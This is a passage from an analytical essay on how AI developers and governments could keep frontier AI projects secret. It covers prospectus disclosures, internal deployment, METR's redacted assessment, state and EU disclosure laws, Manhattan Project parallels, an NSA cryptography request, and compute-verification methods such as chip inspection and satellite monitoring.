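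## How the funder would change secrecy

Developers can only agree to slow down together if each can check on the others, so secrecy affects the pace of development as well as public oversight. An outsider might not know that a project exists, how large it is, what its models can do or how they work. Each of these facts requires different evidence. Satellite photographs can show the size of a data centre but don't reveal anything about the models inside it. Customers can use a model for months without learning how the company trained it.

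The table gives a rough judgement of how well each kind of funder could keep each secret.

| Funder | That the project exists | How large it is | What its models can do | How they work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that sells models or shares | Can't hide it | Can hide single runs, but not yearly spending | Can hide unreleased models for months | Can hide most methods, though rivals catch up within months |
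| Company with investors but no product | Can't hide it for long | Can hide most of it | Could hide it for years | Can hide most methods, and gives rivals fewer clues |
| One government | Could hide a small project, but probably not one that needs gigawatts | Could hide part of the cost in a secret budget | Can hide it from the public better than from foreign spies | Could hide methods for a few years, unless others rediscover them |
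| Coalition | Can't hide it | Can't hide the budget | Can hide it from outsiders but not from members | Less secure than one government, because more people have access |

### What investors and customers get to see

Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus confidentially on 1 June 2026 and published the full version on 26 October, so the public waited nearly five months for the figures described earlier. But a developer that rents its chips can't fully control who learns how much it rents. While Anthropic's filing was still confidential, Augment pointed out that SpaceX's filing had disclosed the $1.25 billion-a-month computing contract.

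A prospectus can also disclose what photographs can't show, such as a company's plans. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus included plans to set up its own data centres. Mowshowitz read the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic thinks it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. Investors therefore know what the company is trying to do, but not the methods it uses.

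OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public without a prospectus. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft.

Neither company's accounts give the cost of a single training run, and Anthropic's 1e26 disclosure was voluntary.

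### Models that stay inside the company

Companies have to release models to earn revenue, but they can keep their best ones private. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report for Apollo Research by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only within its developer's organisation. Stix and colleagues expect the practice to grow for two reasons. A model that can do AI research may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, and keeping it internal stops rivals from using it.

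Stix and colleagues found limited evidence, because companies disclose so little about internal use. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and kept it from the public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI used some of the time for safety work, which Stix and colleagues commend, so the delays weren't all attempts to get ahead.

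How long a developer can wait before releasing a model depends on who is paying. Anthropic needs customers to cover its computing bills, so it would struggle to keep its best models unreleased for years. Safe Superintelligence has investors but no product, and says that its first product will be a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, outsiders won't be able to test any of its earlier models. A government laboratory would have even less need to show anyone a product.

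Internal models can also be riskier to use. Developers often give their researchers versions that comply with any request, and may let these models read private code or start training runs. Users, journalists and independent researchers find some of the problems in public models, but only the company's staff can find problems in an internal model unless the company gives outsiders access.

Anthropic invited METR to produce the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

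METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than an unsupported claim from a company. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader might have reached a different conclusion, and no outsider can check.

Two versions of the same Anthropic document show what redaction can hide. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

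The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, and also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What the law makes developers disclose

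American state laws and the EU's AI Act now cover some internal models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these laws' requirements as of January 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are internal models covered? | Yes, if the developer uses them "extensively" | Yes, if the developer uses them "extensively" | Probably, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use |
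| Regular reports | Confidential summary of risks from internal use every quarter | Confidential summary of risks from internal use every quarter | Safety framework, plus a detailed report on each model placed on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
| Who decides when a change needs reporting? | The developer | The developer | The developer |

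Neither state defines "extensively". Regulators also receive summaries without the test results behind them, and can't independently find out which models a company is using. California protects some employees who report dangers, which could help regulators learn more, but New York's law doesn't. New York requires developers to register, so its regulators at least know which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast these arrangements with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives.

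The public gets less information than regulators do. In both states, developers must publish a safety framework, but they must publish a report on a particular model only when they offer it to someone outside the company. A bill in Congress would let federal officials request code, training data and model weights, but it would provide no way to enforce those requests against a company that kept its model in-house.

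Most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fall below the state laws' threshold of 1e26 FLOP. The EU's strictest rules start at 1e25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it, so the Commission could hear about a large run before it ends. EU developers must also publish a summary of their training data, but none of these laws requires them to publish their training methods.

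A government could avoid many of these duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### What the Manhattan Project hid

At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people. General Groves kept each group's work secret from the others, so most people knew only what their own jobs required. The Army hid the project's money in other parts of its budget, and only a handful of congressional leaders learned what it was for before the bombing of Hiroshima.

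Harry Truman, whose Senate committee investigated war spending, began asking about the project's plants in 1943. He stopped when the secretary of war asked him to. He got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

American newspapers followed a voluntary censorship code, but information still leaked. In March 1944, the Cleveland Press described a secret city in New Mexico and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head. Army investigators dealt with more than 1,500 cases in which project information had reached unauthorized people.

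The Soviet Union learned far more than the American public did. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Spies at Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, passed on information about the weapon's design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium bomb.

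The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from most of Congress better than from Stalin. A state AI project could fail in the same way, escaping democratic oversight while a rival's spies read its files. Its work might also be easier to copy, because someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, while the Soviet Union still had to build factories to make plutonium.

The spending would be harder to hide now. The United States keeps the details of its intelligence spending secret but publishes the total, which was about $106 billion for the 2024 fiscal year. A project costing $5 billion a year could be hidden in that total, but one as expensive as Anthropic's compute programme, at about $40 billion a year, would take up more than a third of it. Berg and Ho's national project, at $244 billion a year, would be more than twice the total, so Congress would have to approve new money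 and the public would probably notice.

### A request from the National Security Agency

A government can also make privately funded research more secret. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it.

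VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the discussions had been going on since the summer. He says Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing faster than they expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Officials worried that China might steal the work. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the companies had paused.

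Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI replied in a joint statement on 5 December. They confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they had restricted access to the findings and weren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

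The NSA has since challenged the reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so exactly what the agency asked for is in dispute. The companies' own statement still shows that they and the government knew about an important ability of unreleased models for some time before the public did.

VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This rests on his reporting alone, so it's less certain. If he is right, the government already knows more about the leading companies' internal models than the disclosure laws require them to reveal, but no one can hold it to account for how it uses that knowledge.

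The companies may not be able to keep the weaknesses secret for long, since two of them found some independently. In a close precedent from the same field, mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, worked out public-key cryptography by 1973 and kept it secret until 1997. Academics in the United States reinvented it in 1976 and 1977 and published it, so British secrecy delayed the public discovery by only about four years.

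### More members, more inspectors and more leaks

A coalition could hardly hide its existence or its budget, since several legislatures would have to approve the money. How much else it hid would depend on its purpose. CERN's founding treaty requires the laboratory to publish its results. An AI laboratory with the same rule would give its methods to everyone, including rivals. MAGIC, the proposed world monopoly on advanced AI, would be highly secure, so its members would know far more about its work than other countries would.

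Each new member of a joint project brings in more people who could leak its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, came to the Manhattan Project with a team of British scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied on Britain's assurance that Fuchs was trustworthy. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

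But Hall and Greenglass were Americans, so an all-American project would have leaked too. Some coalitions have kept secrets well. Britain and the United States signed an agreement to share intercepted communications in 1946 and didn't publish the text until 2010. That coalition was small and had experienced security services, which might not be true of a new AI coalition.

Members can reduce the danger of hidden work by inspecting one another. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, and the developer would have to show that the records matched the training runs it had declared.

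The inspectors wouldn't need to check many chips. If a share f of the chips has done undeclared work and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips did undeclared work, checking 300 would reveal it about 95% of the time, whether the developer had 100,000 chips or a million. This assumes that the records are reliable and that the inspectors know where all the chips are, so Shavit also wanted governments to track sales of advanced chips.

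### What a large data centre gives away

Very large training runs need buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph. Developers may also need permits for construction and generators. Epoch AI uses such images and permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

Analysts can estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. If a gigawatt site has the same ratio of chips to power as today's largest sites, it could perform about 5e27 FLOP in a hundred days. Analysts can use that figure as an upper limit on a hundred-day training run at the site, but they can't infer from it the run's actual size or what the model can do.

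Independent groups can sometimes check what a company tells the authorities. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed xAI's first data centre in Memphis from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, but the company had sought a permit for 15. Thermal images then showed heat coming from 33 of them.

Epoch AI's 44% isn't the chance that it would find a hidden site, because most of the owners it tracks weren't trying to hide, and some announced their plans. But governments have better satellites, spies and records of chip sales. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia also suggests that outsiders can learn a lot about data centres in China.

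Insiders are another way for a project to come out. The physicist David Robert Grimes published a formula for this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016):

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the number of years and p is the chance that a given person exposes it in a year. Grimes put p at about four in a million. The table applies his formula to a project that lasts three years.

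| People who know the secret | Chance that an insider exposes it within three years |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 6% |
| 50,000 | 42% |
| 125,000 | 69% |

These numbers are only a rough guide. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that all came out, including the NSA surveillance programme exposed by Edward Snowden, and including secrets that are still hidden might lower the estimate. But the formula leaves out satellites, foreign spies and mistakes, which would raise the chance of detection. It also counts only people who know the secret, and most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't.

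Hidden nuclear plants provide some evidence of how long detection takes. Iran began building an enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000, and an exiled opposition group exposed it in August 2002. Syria began building a reactor around 2001, and Israel bombed it in 2007. Intelligence agencies may have suspected these plants earlier, and we don't know about plants that nobody found. Still, even a two-year delay would be a serious problem for AI, because developers can build a working data centre on empty land in less time than that, and a training run may take only a hundred days.

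### Why cheaper runs weaken the check

The physical signs get weaker as training needs less compute. At the same ratio of chips to power, a hundred-day run of 1e28 FLOP needs nearly two gigawatts, about as much electricity as 1.6 million American households use. A run of 1e26 FLOP over the same period needs about 20 megawatts, which is within the range of an ordinary data centre. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 1e28 FLOP to train today will take 1e26 in a little over four years.

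backslashN therefore called Anthropic's 1e26 disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would require developers to share their improvements in methods publicly. Its reasoning is that this would be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If a dangerous model needs only a small cluster, that reasoning fails sooner. Another commenter thought a pause under Plan A could still work but couldn't last as long.

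Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He estimated that if newer methods are three times as efficient as those behind Fable 5.0, a hidden project would still need 1e26 FLOP to match that model, and more to match Fable 5.2. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would then have many more sites to watch.

A hidden project would also need to know the methods. If leading developers keep them secret, the project would have to rediscover them through experiments, which would take far more chips and staff than one training run and make the project easier to find. Publishing the methods would make those experiments unnecessary. Plan A would make it easier for countries to trust one another's declared projects, but it would also make an undeclared project cheaper.
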